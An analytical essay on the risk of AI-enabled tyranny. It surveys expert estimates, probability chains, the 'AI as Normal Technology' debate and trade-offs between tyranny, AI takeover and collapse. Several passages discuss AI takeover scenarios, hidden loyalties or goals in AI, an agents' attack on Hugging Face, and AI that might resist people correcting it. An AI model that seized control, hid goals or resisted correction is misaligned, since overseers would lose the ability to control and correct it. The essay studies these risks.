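Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed expert ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. About 80 claimed expertise in "power centralization".

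Those experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 25 per cent. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, they estimated 11 per cent. It ranked fourth of the 24 risks for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the three above it all scored 3.49, so the exact order means little. When the whole panel chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8 per cent.

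The 18 per cent covers more than tyranny, so it can't be read as an estimate of the chance of tyranny. The category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". One expert justified a rating by noting that ten companies made up 38 per cent of the value of a leading American share index, and another was thinking of large companies driving AI start-ups out of business. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong in the same class as 100 million deaths instead of one million. It would also be impossible to confirm by 2030 that a regime had become permanent.

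The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. But the experts answered before the events of 2026, including the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the US government's dispute with Anthropic.

Other published figures measure different risks. Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from several causes, but grouped dystopia with other human-made risks. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters were asked about extinction, so a tyranny that left people alive would not count.

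| Source and date of estimate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Will AI-driven concentration of power and wealth cause catastrophic harm by 2030? | 18%, or 11% with precautions |
| Ord, 2020 | Will "other" human-made risks, including dystopia, cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years? | 1 in 50 |
| Ord, 2020 | Will AI with the wrong goals cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years? | 1 in 10 |
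| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |

Caplan's 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government comes to about half a per cent a century if spread evenly over his thousand years. His figure and Ord's 1 in 50 are the closest there are to estimates of the risk of permanent tyranny, and each is one person's judgement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found that 73 per cent thought a less extreme danger, authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

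More evidence could narrow some of these differences. For *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

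LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead, a premise that bears directly on tyranny. Researchers can check this by measuring how far other developers trail the leaders. The study covers only one podcast's guests and does not examine tyranny separately, though values may matter more there. Someone who agrees with Taylor that people under a benevolent master are still unfree will object to concentrated control even if nobody expects the ruler to abuse it.

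### Why it could be a main risk

A tyranny could come from AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Solving the technical problem of alignment, which is to keep an AI's goals from conflicting with those of the people it is supposed to serve, would therefore not remove this danger. A takeover by misaligned AI, by contrast, requires a failure by its makers.

There are also people with reasons to attempt it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how almost all global power might end up with one country, one company or even one person. Besides the kinds of plotters Forethought describes, it considers foreign enemies, who might find an automated army an especially tempting target because they could hack it to use it as well as to disable it. The paper also describes an economic route, in which a country or company with a temporary lead in AI makes that lead permanent by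 claiming unexploited sources of power.

The third reason is that people have seized countries many times, and some of them have built totalitarian states that killed millions. There is no known case of an AI taking over a country.

Bales connects this danger to fragility in a way that resembles the argument about optimised societies. He describes how AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with problems:

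- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave the state less able to act.
- Repeated cyberattacks and other emergencies could exhaust officials and hospitals, as Covid did in Britain.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and have less reason to repair it.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

A society in this condition would find it harder to break up a monopoly or stop a ruler who was gathering power. It would have lost its reserves of trust and its capacity to govern, which matter as much here as spare power stations. Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately focuses on how AI could do harm, leaving out most of the ways it could help.

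Each of these reasons has a reply. A tyrant's opponents are also motivated and can also use AI. The precedents are much better evidence that tyranny can be severe than that it can be permanent, because the worst regimes either fell or became milder. A lead in AI is also less secure than some accounts suggest. In 2026 the best open models were only months behind the leading ones, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI's advantages compound until the resulting concentration of power is nearly impossible to reverse.

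The first reason also applies only if a ruler who replaces people with AI can rely on it to obey him. Progress in controlling AI would therefore make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give a would-be tyrant the reliably obedient AI he now lacks.

### How many steps have to hold

Permanent tyranny requires several things to happen together, and a story with many steps can seem more likely than it is. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials this century. If it does, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one small group controls enough of it to seize power, and a 30 per cent chance that such a group tries and succeeds. The resulting regime then has a 20 per cent chance of extending its control over all or nearly all of the world, and a 20 per cent chance of lasting so long that nobody can ever correct it. Multiplying the five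 figures gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny.

But success at one step can make the next much easier. A group with an obedient army would be more likely to try to take power, and the army could help it defeat rivals and suppress revolts. If the last three chances were 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the total would be 1.5 per cent, more than ten times as much. Other routes, which the calculation leaves out, would add to the total. All these numbers are guesses, but small changes in several of them can turn a negligible risk into one comparable with Ord's.

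The length of the chain is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions of lock-in, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a temporary tyranny in one country, which needs only the first three steps. Under the first set of figures, a temporary tyranny has a 3 per cent chance, about 25 times the chance of a permanent one.

### AI as a normal technology

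In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change society fast enough for most of these scenarios. They describe what they consider the median outcome but give no probabilities. They compare AI with earlier general technologies and distinguish three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, illustrates with a language model. Building a better model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion usually takes longest because firms must change how they work and regulators must be satisfied.

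In his slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. On catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track." If he is right, courts and legislatures will have time to notice when AI begins to replace the people who restrain a ruler.

But law firms are a poor guide to how soon a ruler could use AI, because he needs it only in the police, the army and perhaps one ministry, and he can order them to use it. Chinese police forces were buying facial recognition years before most businesses had a use for it. Adoption can still be slow in a dictatorship, because officials may not use a system properly even when ordered to. Police in Xinjiang, for example, avoided flagging people. Slow change also gives less protection against gradual disempowerment.

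Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate what AI can do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. This weakens their case about AI's abilities more than their case about how quickly institutions adopt it. Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development is a greater challenge, because a company can use AI for AI research without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it.

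*AI as Normal Technology* counts concentrated power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian government among large systemic risks that fall short of catastrophe. It argues that these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. It also calls for policy that prevents power from concentrating, often by making AI more widely available. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" was not meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that resilience, its main answer to catastrophic risks, is also important against more diffuse ones. So this view rejects the idea of a sudden, permanent tyranny but still supports many of the protections that people worried about one would want.

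### Old tyranny or a new kind

A sceptic could accept all the evidence of AI-supported repression but still deny that it shows anything new. The Stasi watched all of East Germany with paper files, and the authorities in Xinjiang used simple rules to decide whom to send to the camps. On this view, AI is one more tool of ordinary authoritarianism, and the remedies are the old ones, such as independent courts, elections and a free press.

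This explains the record so far better than a new category does. AI has made surveillance cheaper and helped Chinese police contain local unrest, but no regime is known to have survived because of it. A ruler who could govern without willing soldiers and officials would be new, but that remains a forecast.

The forecast can be tested, though the results may come late. Suppose 50 autocratic regimes each have a 5 per cent chance of ending in any year. About 20 of them would end within a decade. If AI halved the yearly risk, about 11 would. Researchers would need most of that decade to distinguish the difference from chance, and longer if only some of the regimes used AI heavily. Government spending on soldiers and police might give earlier warning. If rulers began to cut their security forces without facing more coups or revolts, the old limit on their power would be weakening.

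If the danger is that a regime becomes impossible to remove, waiting for proof would be unwise. People do not need to agree on whether AI-supported tyranny is a new kind of danger before they protect their courts, because the old remedies would help in either case.

### Tyranny, takeover and collapse

Money and attention spent on preventing tyranny cannot go to other dangers, some of which may be more urgent. The LessWrong reply describes biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, and the Delphi panel thought precautions would do more against several other risks than against power centralisation. It estimated that they would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about 39 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 58 per cent for competition between developers. These comparisons are rough because the experts did not all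 have the same precautions in mind, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask them which measures would work or what they would cost.

The choice is often less stark, because the risks share causes. Tyranny and takeover by AI both become easier when machines control weapons and essential services. Auditors can also use the same methods to check an AI for hidden loyalty to a company's founder and for goals it acquired by accident. Bales also argues that concentrated power could lead to takeover, because AI systems that work for a very powerful ruler start with much of the power they would need. If the ruler had already dismissed everyone able to resist him, the people who could have resisted those systems would be gone too.

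Dependence on a few systems can lead to collapse as well as tyranny. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports that optimisation by AI could erode the resilience of food and water supplies. One expert interviewed for it therefore recommended using a variety of crops and techniques. Such variety, like separate power grids, protects people against coercion as well as accidents. Collapse requires fewer steps than permanent tyranny because a large enough shock can cause it without anyone seeking to rule. However, a society can usually rebuild after a collapse if enough people and knowledge survive.

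An AI takeover could kill everyone, while a tyrant may keep his subjects alive even when he has no use for them, so a future generation might still free itself. If the two are equally likely, an AI takeover is therefore the more serious risk.

Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, though this depends on how governments carry out the measure.

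| Measure | Tyranny | Takeover by AI | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the leading developers into one guarded project | More likely | Less likely if it ends a race | More likely if everyone relies on its model |
| Release the strongest models openly | Less likely | More likely | More likely through misuse |
| Make AI reliably obey its owner | More likely | Less likely | Less likely through accidents |
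| Test AI for hidden goals and loyalties | Less likely | Less likely | Little effect |
| Let a government run essential services by decree in emergencies | More likely | Little effect | Less likely at first |
| Keep manual methods and separate regional systems | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

The sharpest conflict is over how many groups should have the most powerful AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that wider access helps terrorists. It also warns that wider access makes loss of control more likely, because any agreement to pause has to include every group able to develop advanced AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping AI from spreading creates single points of failure and concentrates power. Both sets of risks are real. Forethought suggests deciding separately for each capability how widely to share it, but this only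 partly avoids the conflict.

There is a similar conflict over how obedient AI should be. AI trained to refuse orders that would help a coup might also resist people trying to correct its mistakes. Developers could require it to refuse only by stopping work, not by taking control or preventing anyone from switching it off. A plotter would then lose its help, and people would still decide what happens next.
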